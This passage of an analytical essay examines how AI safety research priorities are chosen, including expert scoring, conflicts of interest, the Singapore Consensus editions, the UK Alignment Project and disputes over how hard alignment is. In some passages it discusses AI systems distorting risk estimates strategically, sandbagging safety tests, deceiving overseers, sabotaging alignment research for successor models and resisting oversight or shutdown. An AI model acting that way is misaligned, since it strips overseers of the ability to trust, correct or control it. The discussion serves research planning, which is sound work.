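Equal shares are a reasonable guess when nothing is known about the existing groups. But the formula assumes that the groups divide a fixed amount of value. This assumption fits a shared glossary better than a safeguard that developers would like in two independent versions. The formula also penalises problems that need several teams before anyone makes progress.

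### Merging and moving items after the vote

The researchers began their final list with the ten highest-scoring projects on each measure. They write that two projects were in both top tens, but their tables show only one, the assessment and auditing protocols. That leaves 19 different projects. They then merged three projects about sharing information into one and added the project ranked eleventh on cost-effectiveness, for a total of 18.

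The merged item kept the best rank of any of its three components on each measure. It placed second on importance, where the components scored 46.75, 37.89 and 32.50, and sixth on cost-effectiveness, where they scored 0.14, 0.08 and 0.59. The importance rank came from sharing intelligence with AI companies, and the cost-effectiveness rank came from a cheaper project on protocols for reporting incidents. A reader could wrongly conclude that one project is both very important and good value, but no single component ranked near the top on both. Averaging the three would have put the merged item fifth on importance and outside the top ten on cost-effectiveness.

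Averaging the original projects' ratings isn't clearly right either, since nobody rated the combined project. Organisers can avoid the problem by merging projects before the vote, or by asking participants to rate the combined project afterwards, which takes a minute by email.

Another late decision removed the assessment and auditing protocols from the published top ten for cost-effectiveness because they already appear under importance. They had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, so anyone who reads only that list will miss a leading item. Two other items appear in both lists. Publishing the full table of 68 scores beside the edited lists would let readers distinguish the experts' ranking from the editors' changes.

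### Conveners who sell what the agenda recommends

Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. Its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and co-wrote or reviewed the agenda's sections. Two of the authors, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, founded the company and own shares in it. The agenda recommends auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications, which had the second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the agenda has a chapter on governing agents.

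A statement at the front of *AI Security Priorities* sets all this out. RAND gave the statement to peer reviewers who had no financial interest in the outcome, and asked them whether any feature of the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. *AI Security Priorities* says that reviewers scrutinise a paper more closely when they are told about conflicts, but cites no study. RAND also had a conflict in arranging the review, because its own staff had co-written the paper, though this is a much weaker conflict than owning shares.

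Disclosure helps readers decide what to check. The red-teaming specifications, for example, scored 18.00 for importance, about half the tenth-placed project's score. They reached the agenda because experts thought they would take little effort, because the researchers found little existing work, or both. A sceptical reader would therefore want to see the effort scores and the list of existing work, and needn't worry much about the importance vote.

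Disclosing that Irregular would benefit from the red-teaming project doesn't correct the project's score or let readers tell how highly it should rank. Irregular's staff may also favour red-teaming because they have seen how badly it is often done, which is a good reason to rank it highly. Disclosure also can't add a project to the list if nobody proposed it because it would have reduced demand for outside auditors.

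The statement also covers only the authors. Seven of the 14 people who rated importance came from industry, but all 14 are anonymous, so readers can't tell which raters work for companies that would profit. An organiser can keep names private and still ask each rater, "Would your employer gain if this project received money?" As with ratings of one's own field, the organiser could then publish the ranking with and without the ratings from people who answered yes.

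More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a related open letter about outside organisations that assess risks from within AI companies. It asks these evaluators to mitigate conflicts of interest as well as disclose them. It says that, at a minimum, the companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings.

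Applying that standard to priority-setting would leave a panel less able to judge effort, because it would exclude people who hope to sell solutions, and they are often the ones who know which solutions are feasible. A forum post, *the ai infrastructure security shortlist*, describes how ideas in this field become products: a policy organisation such as RAND identifies a goal, a technical company such as Irregular develops a solution, and customers may then buy it.

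A better compromise is to let companies with something to sell propose projects and explain how hard they would be, and have people without such interests choose the scale, count existing efforts and decide what to merge. Those decisions had large effects in this case, and none of them requires experience running a security business.

### What recruitment through networks does to a panel

The security researchers relied on professional networks, which had practical advantages. Senior people are more likely to give up a day for someone they know, and the organisers know who has relevant experience. Even so, only five of 30 people gave a scoping interview.

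The conveners already knew one another too. Lahav and RAND's Sella Nevo, later a senior author of the agenda, gave a joint talk in February 2025, *The AI Security Landscape* (Nevo, 2025). That June, Nevo and Nicole Nichols of the security company Palo Alto Networks helped write Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), which came from another expert meeting that RAND and Palo Alto Networks helped convene. Nichols also co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. Such ties are normal in a small field and help projects get finished, but they also make it likely that the people choosing the panel share many assumptions.

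Suppose 30% of a field doubts that a popular approach works, but only 10% of the organisers' contacts do. A panel of 14 people drawn at random from the field would have less than a 1% chance of including no doubters. If the organisers draw the panel from their contacts, that chance rises to 23%. The average number of doubters falls from about four to between one and two, and one person may find it hard to keep raising an objection that nobody else shares.

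Overlapping networks also make separate agendas less independent than they look. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February, seven months before an agenda on risk modelling from the non-profit SaferAI. Four of the SaferAI paper's 11 authors had also worked on the earlier one. If both recommend the same question, a funder should count that as less than two independent endorsements.

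Irregular presents its paper as a "field-wide agenda" with input from more than 20 experts. The agenda covers a wide range of subjects, but the method can't show that the field agrees with it. Irregular also warns in the appendix that recruitment through networks may have biased the sample.

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) drew on a two-day workshop in September 2025 that instead took open applications. Its 70 participants came from 43 institutions in eight countries, roughly half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. All of them completed a survey beforehand on future directions and barriers to progress, and the organisers used the responses to choose discussion topics. Each topic had two leaders with different expertise, and six mixed groups rotated between topics.

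Applications can bring in people whom the organisers have never met, but they introduce a different bias, because people who think a topic is overrated rarely apply for a workshop on it. The call for the two-day workshop was for people interested in interdisciplinary research on human–AI teams. Asked about barriers to progress, participants most often named a lack of theory about how people and AI interact. They may be right, but a group that had applied to discuss the subject was likely to give that answer anyway.

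Organisers can invite some participants and offer the remaining places to applicants. They can also ask each invited expert to nominate someone who disagrees with them, and record how every participant heard about the event. If the applicants and the organisers' contacts produce similar top-ten lists, the recruitment method probably didn't determine the result.

### A workshop that recorded reasons instead of scores

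The SaferAI agenda, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), came from a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Risk modelling here means tracing the steps by which an AI system's abilities could lead to harm and estimating the probability of each. Jackson, Raman and colleagues combined the workshop discussion with literature reviews and their own later analysis to produce a shortlist of 15 research areas. The paper reports no ratings or votes, and the areas are in no order of priority.

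Without scores, the agenda had room to describe its questions in detail. One open question is how risk models should handle abilities that improve together. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection, yet most current risk models treat such steps as independent. Accounting for these links is difficult because ten parameters have 45 possible pairs. Someone looking for a project could start much more easily from that description than from a heading such as "model structure" with a score of 4.2.

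Jackson and colleagues also set out to distinguish questions that need better data from those that involve conceptual disagreement or institutional obstacles, and to identify which questions others depend on. For instance, researchers could design a system that flags outdated assumptions in a risk model, but it will be of little use until somebody decides who may see incident reports and records of how people use AI systems. A scored list can miss such dependencies. If work on a valuable question B can't begin until question A is answered, raters who judge each item separately may still put A near the bottom because it is worth little by itself, when it should come first.

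Readers can't tell how many participants held each view. The paper mentions "broad agreement" that tests of AI systems should be tailored to specific risk scenarios, which could mean 13 of the 22 participants or all of them. It also reports that participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. Since 11 authors interpreted the discussion and added their own analysis, the short list may reflect their own priorities more than the participants'. A ten-minute private vote on the 15 areas would have shown which ones participants considered most important.

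Intellectual interests matter here as well as financial ones. The paper compares what it calls "two leading proposals" for modelling AI risk. Malcolm Murray, one of its three main authors, led one, and Krystal Jackson led the other. They know these methods better than almost anyone, and the paper does describe weaknesses in the second. But researchers with a third approach might have drawn up different open questions. An outside specialist could have written the comparison, or at least chosen which methods to include.

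Workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models built on different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of the annual damage from an attack but rank the same defence higher, and that ranking may be all a decision-maker needs. Organisers of any shortlist can similarly rank the items under several scoring rules and trust those that do well each time.

Participants also discussed using language models as simulated experts, because human specialists who understand both AI and, say, biological weapons are scarce and expensive. Some doubted that the estimates would be valid, but there was strong interest in testing them. Jackson and colleagues cite a study by Selby and colleagues in which language models produced informative estimates but were biased towards well-represented contexts and inconsistent with one another. They also point out that using AI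 systems to estimate the risks of AI is circular, because the systems making the estimates have much the same origins as those being assessed, and that a capable system might even distort its answers strategically.

### Whether AI tools steer the agenda

The International Programme on AI Evaluation's *Open Problems in AI Evaluation*, from December 2026, extends this concern from estimating risks to choosing questions. Researchers increasingly use AI at every stage of their work. If they also use it to decide what to study about AI, they may neglect problems that AI systems can't recognize and give too much attention to those the systems recognize easily. The programme calls this "AI-mediated drift".

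The drift could happen without anyone handing a decision over to an AI assistant. Suppose 50 researchers each ask the same assistant for promising questions before submitting one to a workshop. If the assistant puts one question first in 30% of conversations, and the researchers follow its suggestion, about 15 of them will submit that question. The organisers will see 15 separate submissions and may conclude that the field cares deeply about the subject. A question that the assistant puts first in 1% of conversations will probably not appear. If the popular question then attracts papers, and developers train the next assistant on them, that assistant may suggest the question even more often.

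The AI judges and debating AI agents described earlier offered much less variety than you would expect from their number, but this may not hold for AI systems that suggest research questions. The judges and agents were grading items or solving problems with a correct answer. Suggesting research questions is a more open task, and a user can ask for unusual ideas, compare several models or supply papers from a neglected field.

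AI tools could also widen an agenda. An assistant can search literature that a panel of 14 people has never read, and it may suggest a question that people recruited through the organisers' networks would all have missed. But AI tools have blind spots too, and the danger is greatest when everyone consults the same few models and nobody records it. Organisers would gain more from an AI-generated list that they label as such and compare with a human one.

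The programme's response has two parts. The first is a catalogue of 39 problems in seven categories, which human experts chose from the top down. They adapted the categories from research on how science works, including how researchers carry out, validate and report studies. They deliberately avoided the usual divisions between safety, fairness and capabilities, which may help reveal problems that fall between specialities. Many entries, such as "Low reproducibility", describe weaknesses in the field that researchers still have to turn into open questions. AI could also have influenced the experts' choices, through tools they used or papers that others wrote with AI.

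The second part is an online platform where researchers can link specific questions to the 39 problems, assign priorities and record who is working on what. It is meant to be traceable, transparent, independent, plural and open to revision. Unlike a workshop report, the platform can stay current if researchers keep updating it. Its record of ongoing work could then also replace part of the search for existing efforts that the security researchers had to do by hand.

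Open participation has its own risks. A large research group could ask all its members to support its favourite question, and early votes could influence later ones if the platform displays them. AI agents might also submit questions or votes, which would bring back the influence the programme hopes to limit. It would help to verify accounts, hide running totals and report results separately for academics, company staff and government users.

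The programme also hopes to measure how much AI influences the choice of research without being noticed. Organisers could start by asking contributors whether they used an AI assistant, but people may forget or not realise that a colleague's suggestion came from one. An experiment would give a clearer answer. Organisers could ask a randomly chosen half of the contributors to write down their questions before consulting any AI tool, let the other half work as usual, and compare how many different questions each group submits and which subjects only one group raises.

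## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

Singapore's government tried to get people from competing companies and rival states to put their names on one document, the Singapore Consensus. This is harder than collecting priorities on an open platform, where nobody has to agree on them. The first edition came out in May 2025 and the second in July 2026. Each has more than 100 contributors, and neither ranks its topics.

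### How the first edition came about

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes its process in a few paragraphs. A planning committee of eight prepared a draft for consultation. Its members were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Montreal institute Mila, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments, and on existing research agendas. The paper names 13 of these agendas, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as the catalogue by Anwar and colleagues.

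All participants received the draft. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the writers revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments. They published it on 8 May.

The document sorts technical research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves. The document leaves out research on AI policy.

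Song and colleagues report no votes, dissenting views, rejected topics or order of priority. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal, but it only identifies them. Readers can't tell whether a topic was included because ninety participants thought it urgent or because nobody objected to it.

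### Starting from a draft

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A draft can have a similar effect on a discussion, because participants only have to decide whether anything in it is unacceptable, rather than what matters most. Starting from a draft may be the only practical way for 100 people to produce a document in one day, but they then mostly edit the committee's choices instead of making their own.

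Adding a topic to a draft is also easier than removing one, because adding it takes only a paragraph, while removing it means telling a colleague in the same room that their subject doesn't belong. If each participant has an independent 5% chance of objecting to the removal of a given topic, the chance that somebody objects is 34% in a committee of eight and over 99% in a group of 100.

The choice of sources also made agreement easier. The committee had drawn on agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and staff from all four were among the contributors, so they were likely to find their own priorities already in the draft. The broad structure came from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and one of the writing coordinators, Sören Mindermann, had both worked on. The Consensus is therefore weak evidence that the wider field would have divided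 the subject the same way if it had started afresh.

The second edition contains a small example of this kind of anchoring. In 2025, the writers said that areas suitable for cooperation between rivals "span sections 1-3" of the document. The phrase is unchanged in the 2026 edition, although that edition has four main sections and the writers identify more such areas in the fourth. The slip is harmless, but it shows that a sentence can survive several rounds of comments from a large group just because it was there at the start.

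Organisers could measure the effect by asking each participant for their five most important questions before sending out the draft, then counting how many of those the draft lacks. They could also publish the draft beside the final text so readers can see what the discussion changed.

### What changed in the second edition

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the second process in almost the same words used for the first. The steering committee grew to 14 and included all eight members of the 2025 committee. Four of the six new members had contributed to the first edition. Two of the three lead writers, Mindermann and Stephen Casper, had been writing coordinators in 2025.

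| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 8 people | 14 people, including the same 8 |
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 17–19 May 2026 |
| Publication | 8 May 2025 | July 2026 |
| Participants | more than 100, from 11 countries | more than 100, from 13 countries |
| Main areas | risk assessment, development, control | the same three, plus societal resilience |
| Priorities singled out as critical | none | three |
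| Companion report | none | managing the risks of AI agents |

The meeting dates come from *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the event page of IMDA, the Singapore government agency that organised the meeting. Bengio and colleagues give the dates as 18–19 May.

They again report no votes or rejected topics, but they are more open about disagreement. Their conclusion mentions a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities" and then concedes that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. Both statements can be true if the contributors agreed on what belongs in the document but not on what should come first. A funder needs to know that order, but the writers don't say who disagreed or about what. They also acknowledge that they wrote in English and that their contributors represent only some parts of the world.

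The most visible change is the fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from failures and misuse of AI. It was a subsection of control in 2025 and became a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Its methods for tracing AI-generated content, identifying models and tracking computer hardware were already in the first edition, under control. A more substantial change is the attention to AI systems that developers use internally, often before any outsider has seen them.

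Bengio and colleagues also single out three priorities as critical in light of the past year:

- preventing misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual imagery, and making society more resilient to it
- making open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, safer as they approach the abilities of the best closed models
- finding tests and methods of alignment and control that still work when an AI system resists oversight

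The companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it, and describes how companies currently apply them. Bengio and colleagues say that some principles already have workable tools, but others still need research, especially those for systems of many agents.

The 2025 edition had an entry on agent foundations and corrigibility, which means ensuring that an authorised person can change a system's goals or shut it down. The corresponding part of the 2026 edition has no such entry, and the writers don't explain why. They may have thought the work less promising, as the specialists in the IAPS survey did, or they may have kept only topics with recent developments to report. A short list of removed topics, with a reason for each, would have made this clear.

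### How quickly the list aged

In January 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was still "assessing the need for a second edition" of the meeting (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*). The participants met again in Singapore four months later. IMDA explained that AI capabilities had improved significantly, companies were expected to deploy many more AI agents, and misuse had grown.

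About fifteen months passed between the first meeting and the publication of the second edition. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, by the time the second edition appeared, open-weight models had gained most of the abilities that only closed models had at the time of the first meeting. A safeguard that works only on a developer's own servers could therefore go from covering nearly every dangerous model to covering some of them within the life of one edition.

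The second edition changed the headings less than the judgements under them. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that mechanistic interpretability techniques "uniquely allow" researchers to assess what happens inside a model. A year later, Bengio and colleagues said it was unclear how much unique practical value these techniques offer. The second edition also kept scalable oversight, which uses weaker or more trusted systems to supervise stronger ones, but added a warning about "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that brings no net benefit for safety. It points out that better oversight methods could also help developers build systems too capable for people to monitor.

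A funder who compared only the two tables of contents would miss both changes. The headings are durable because they are broad. "Scalable oversight" would be a reasonable heading whether the research was going well or badly, so for most topics the 2026 edition adds short notes on recent updates, advantages and challenges. A few specialists could revise those notes every few months, and the organisers could reserve the large meeting for deciding whether the topics are still right.

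The first edition appeared twelve days after its meeting, but the second took about two months. That delay matters because Bengio and colleagues say that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical "on the timescale of several months", and two months is a large part of the time in which that advice is most useful.

### Why rivals might share priorities

The organisers' case started from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a joint declaration on AI. Tegmark told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that the summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He argued that companies can share their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce", and that rival governments don't want disasters in one another's countries.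 Xue Lan saw the Singapore Consensus as a promising sign at a time of geopolitical fragmentation.

Song and colleagues call the research that rivals could share "areas of mutual interest". They compare these rivals to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards, because a safety advance may bring little competitive advantage and an accident damages everyone.

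Suppose a serious incident at one AI company would cost a rival £500 million in lost customers and new regulation. If sharing a safety method would lower the chance of that incident from 10% to 8%, sharing is worth £10 million to the rival. The argument for sharing holds unless the rival would earn more than that by keeping the method to itself.

Some research passes this test easily. Bengio and colleagues cite filters that remove child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data. Such filters are easy to share, and no developer benefits from having that material in its data. Bengio and colleagues make a similar case for reporting incidents, and for hardware that could prove, without revealing a company's or state's secrets, that it is keeping its commitments.

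But the research that companies can share without losing much commercial advantage may not be the research that matters most. A reliable way to supervise very capable systems might prevent far more harm than a data filter, but it might also help a company build a better product, which gives the company more reason to keep it secret. Because companies are unlikely to pool such work, a public funder could decide to pay for it.

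Mutual interest also helps explain why the document is so broad. Song and colleagues tried to include the terms and topics that researchers from different sectors suggested, and they say that their definitions are no better than anyone else's. One can defend this breadth as necessary for a long list of contributors, since deleting a topic risks losing the people who work on it. A government may pay more attention to 100 names from both China and the United States than to 20 names on a sharper document.

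That defence is stronger for some purposes than for others. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials from IMDA, lists three hopes for the Consensus: that it would provide a common language for countries, encourage universities to take up safety research, and serve as a research roadmap. Breadth helps with the first two, because a country or university can find something in the document that suits it, but a roadmap also needs to show what to do first.

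### Whether such a broad list can guide anyone

An obvious objection to the consensus is that it excludes too little to guide much. The second edition includes a guide for policymakers with the research directions that "experts judge most urgent" in seven fields, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. The guide refers to 16 of the edition's 21 subsections at the most detailed numbered level, so a funder who relied on it would have ruled out less than a quarter of them.

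The guide is also only one of several overlapping sets of priorities. The others include the three critical priorities and the main sections' recommendations for further research in response to 13 recent developments. The writers don't say which set takes precedence.

The omissions are more informative, but hard to interpret. The guide doesn't mention five of the subsections, including the one on interpretability, which several of the specialists McLean interviewed had favoured. The contributors may now consider interpretability less urgent, or the writers may have found it hard to match with any of the seven policy fields. The writers don't explain how they selected the directions.

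The objection is less convincing for someone who has already chosen a topic. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that the best methods for making open-weight models lose dangerous knowledge, known as unlearning, withstand only several hundred steps of retraining meant to restore it. A researcher can compare a new method against that result. By contrast, "understanding AI's diffuse downstream impacts" is a theme that somebody still has to turn into an open question.

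Some entries would also help a funder decide not to pay for more research. The writers consider the science on sexual imagery of children comparatively mature and say the main obstacles are in standardisation and adoption, and in safeguards that users can strip out. A funder could reasonably put money into getting companies to adopt existing detection tools before paying for new ones.

The organisers could have produced a ranking without losing any contributors. For instance, they could have asked each contributor to divide 100 points privately among the 21 subsections, then published the totals and the spread of opinion. Nobody would have had to endorse the result. There were more than 100 possible voters, so responses from half of them would have been enough to meet the 45 to 55 scorers that Yoshida and colleagues recommend.

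### What a contributor's name means

The first edition includes a disclaimer that contributors' views don't necessarily reflect those of their organisations, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. It also doesn't clearly commit the researcher to every recommendation, because both editions describe the list as the conference participants who contributed, and neither describes a step in which those people approved the final wording. Someone with a serious objection could presumably have asked the organisers to remove their name, but the list doesn't show how strongly the people on it agreed or how carefully they read the draft.

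Public accounts of the document gave the participants' names more weight. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says the participants came together to "demonstrate consensus". Davies wrote that leaders from 11 countries had attended, and reported Tegmark's view that governments and technology companies agreed on AI safety. Officials and company staff did take part, but this did not mean that their governments or companies had adopted a position, as the refusals in Paris had shown.

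A contributor's organisation may also treat the document as part of its own work. FAR.AI, whose chief executive Adam Gleave contributed in 2025, lists *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* among its research. This suggests that FAR.AI was happy to be associated with the document, but does not suggest that the document changed FAR.AI's plans.

The contributors' names still have some value. A civil servant who wants advice on testing AI agents can use them as a list of people to call. A contributor would also find it awkward to dismiss the whole subject of loss of control after helping to write a document with a section on it. These commitments are modest, and none involves money or staff.

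Organisers could make the list of names more informative by letting contributors state whether they commented on the draft, endorse the whole document, or endorse it except for certain sections. Organisations could sign separately. Probably fewer than 100 contributors would endorse the whole document, but readers would know what those contributors had agreed to.

### Signs of uptake

Funding calls that credit the Consensus are hard to find. *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in national AI research and development plan* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), includes responsible AI among the priorities for new research centres. But the plan builds on earlier research programmes, and "responsible AI" is too broad a priority to trace to one document.

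In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation and four partners, including Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences, invite proposals on the safety of interacting AI agents. Both editions of the Consensus cover this subject. This match is closer, but it can be misleading, because the funders support their case with work by Dafoe and Hammond and their co-writers that the Consensus also cites. The simplest explanation is that the funders and the Consensus writers had read the same papers.

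Funders can also influence the list. The UK AI Security Institute's agenda was one of the sources for the 2025 draft, and three of the institute's staff were contributors. If the institute later funds a topic in the Consensus, it may be following its own plans rather than the Consensus.

The organisers have made the clearest use of the Consensus so far, by building the second edition on the first. The Consensus may also have shaped private conversations or given a ministry confidence to fund work it was already considering, and its second edition is too recent to appear in many published papers. As in medicine, however, researchers may cite a list mainly to strengthen the case for work they already planned.

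The changes between editions allow a better test of whether the consensus influences funding, much like comparing listed and unlisted questions in medicine. Open-weight safety became a critical priority in July 2026, while many other topics kept their old status, so researchers could compare how funding for each grows. New incidents could have caused both the change in priority and any increase in funding, so researchers would also need to ask funders what influenced their decisions.

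### A list with money behind it

In the Alignment Project, a grant programme led by the UK AI Security Institute, the people who write the list of research questions also fund the work. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

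On paper, the UK AI Security Institute's list isn't much narrower than the Consensus. The institute's *Our priority research areas* names two challenges: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try in the first place. It groups questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, but doesn't rank them. The institute also welcomes projects on problems outside the list that address one of the two challenges. When a proposal's relevance is uncertain, the institute encourages the applicant to submit it and decides for itself.

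The real selection comes later, when reviewers choose between proposals. The first round, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects received grants, or about one application in thirteen. A funder can start with a broad list because a limited budget eventually forces a choice, whereas the Consensus has no later stage at which to narrow its list.

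Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* follows a similar pattern. The foundation wrote a list of research areas with its technical advisers and expected to spend about $40 million on proposals over five months.

The Singapore organisers wanted their list to cover areas that people "broadly agreed to be valuable", whereas the UK institute deliberately favoured areas it thought the safety community underrated. Underrated areas are unlikely to have broad agreement behind them, so a consensus process will tend to miss them. Kitcher's model suggests that this matters because the first few researchers on a neglected approach can add more than the next few on a popular one.

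Money also attracted people from outside the field, with grants going to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names professors of management science and statistics among the recipients. Some of them may already have been interested in alignment, but a list's effect is easier to see on people who had to write a proposal in response to it.

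A funder's list has its own bias. The institute acknowledges that it covered some areas in more detail mainly because its staff or collaborators had worked on them, and warns readers not to take the extra detail as a sign of importance. Many of the alignment questions concerned debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, helped propose the method in 2018. Despite the warning, applicants may reasonably suspect that the institute will look favorably on proposals about debate.

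In exchange, a funder can change its list quickly. The UK AI Security Institute didn't need approval from 100 people when it revised the priorities for another grant programme to bring them closer to its own research agenda. The same announcement included changes that applicants had requested over the previous few months.

The fund is also better evidence than a list of names that competitors share interests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support it, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. But the governments involved, the UK, Canada and Australia, are close allies. The Singapore process included Chinese institutions, for which agreeing on a text was presumably much easier than paying into a British fund.

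Funding can end more suddenly than a document goes out of date. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first grants, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes.

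## Reaching agreement between rival research agendas

The Singapore contributors could all accept one list of topics because nobody asked them to rank it. Ranking alignment questions is harder because researchers disagree about what problem they are trying to solve and how difficult it will be. Several methods exist for working across these disagreements, but in the best-documented attempt hardly anyone changed their mind.

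### Different problems under one word

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three common uses of the word "alignment" by what is meant to be aligned, and with what. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what its developers and users want, so a chatbot that invents a source is misaligned. "Social judiciousness" concerns a system's effects on society. A recommendation system that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, is misaligned in this sense if it polarises its users. "Takeover avoidance" concerns future systems that may be more capable than people, pursue goals that people don't share, and hide those goals until nobody can stop them.

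These aims can conflict. A researcher worried about misinformation wants models to make fewer false statements, but one worried about takeover may object that this also makes models more competent. They may worry that a model that better understands its own situation could deceive its overseers or deliberately do badly on a safety test (sandbagging).

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that such conflicts are rare. They accept that some work serves more than one aim. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance while doing little harm to the abilities that matter for task reliability. But they have found no published argument that the aims are broadly complementary. They give examples but no count, so it is unclear how common the conflicts are. If only two of 30 candidate questions divide the camps, organisers can discuss those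 two separately, but a single ranking makes little sense if 15 do.

They also argue that the dispute isn't only about values. Since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they reason, people who give it low priority must find it implausible. That is probably true of many, but someone could take the possibility seriously and still give priority to people AI is harming today.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. Their factual beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and thought that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system. The other group saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own.

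On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the statement that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, while academics gave it 2.93. The averages were closer, at 3.71 and 3.35, on whether advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. A discussion between these groups should probably start with whether people can always turn off badly behaved AIs. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

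The least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share sub-goals such as self-preservation. Field suggests beginning communication with concepts like this one. Ignorance may explain some of the scepticism, but people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

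### How hard the problem might turn out to be

Researchers who all want to avoid an AI takeover can still disagree about what to study, because some expect alignment to be harder than others do. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a graph of how hard it might be, comparing it to building the steam engine, the Apollo programme, and solving P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science that remains unsolved after decades of work.

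Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, uses the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). In the steam-engine case, developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, and he expects them to succeed. He thinks today's models are already fairly well aligned, but that the problem could still be as hard as Apollo because people can check what current models do and may not be able to do the same for later models.

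Two years earlier, Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources. He gave 5–10% to models becoming misaligned just by learning to predict text, and has since lowered that to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning bringing out misaligned "personas", which developers have since seen, but only in forms that are easy to spot. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, that reward a model for gathering resources and influence. He thinks developers have barely encountered that problem, so it is high on his list of things to study. Someone who expects the steam-engine case would work more on the faults developers can already see.

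The comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* show how such a dispute can depend on a technical detail. One critic argued that developers can learn from their failures and use each aligned model to supervise a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model could sabotage the research meant to align its successor, and that the gap between successive models keeps growing because capabilities improve exponentially. Another commenter asked what units he was using. If successive models can complete tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours, the gap grows when measured in hours but stays constant when measured in doublings.

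Neither scale measures how well one model can supervise the next. A panel could turn the argument into an open question by asking how many more faults a supervising model misses when the model it checks can handle tasks twice as long.

The labels on the graph need similar care, because two experts could both answer "Apollo" while imagining very different budgets and timescales. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a later reply to Olah's question, begins by working out how hard a problem each label represents.

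### What the main agendas want answered

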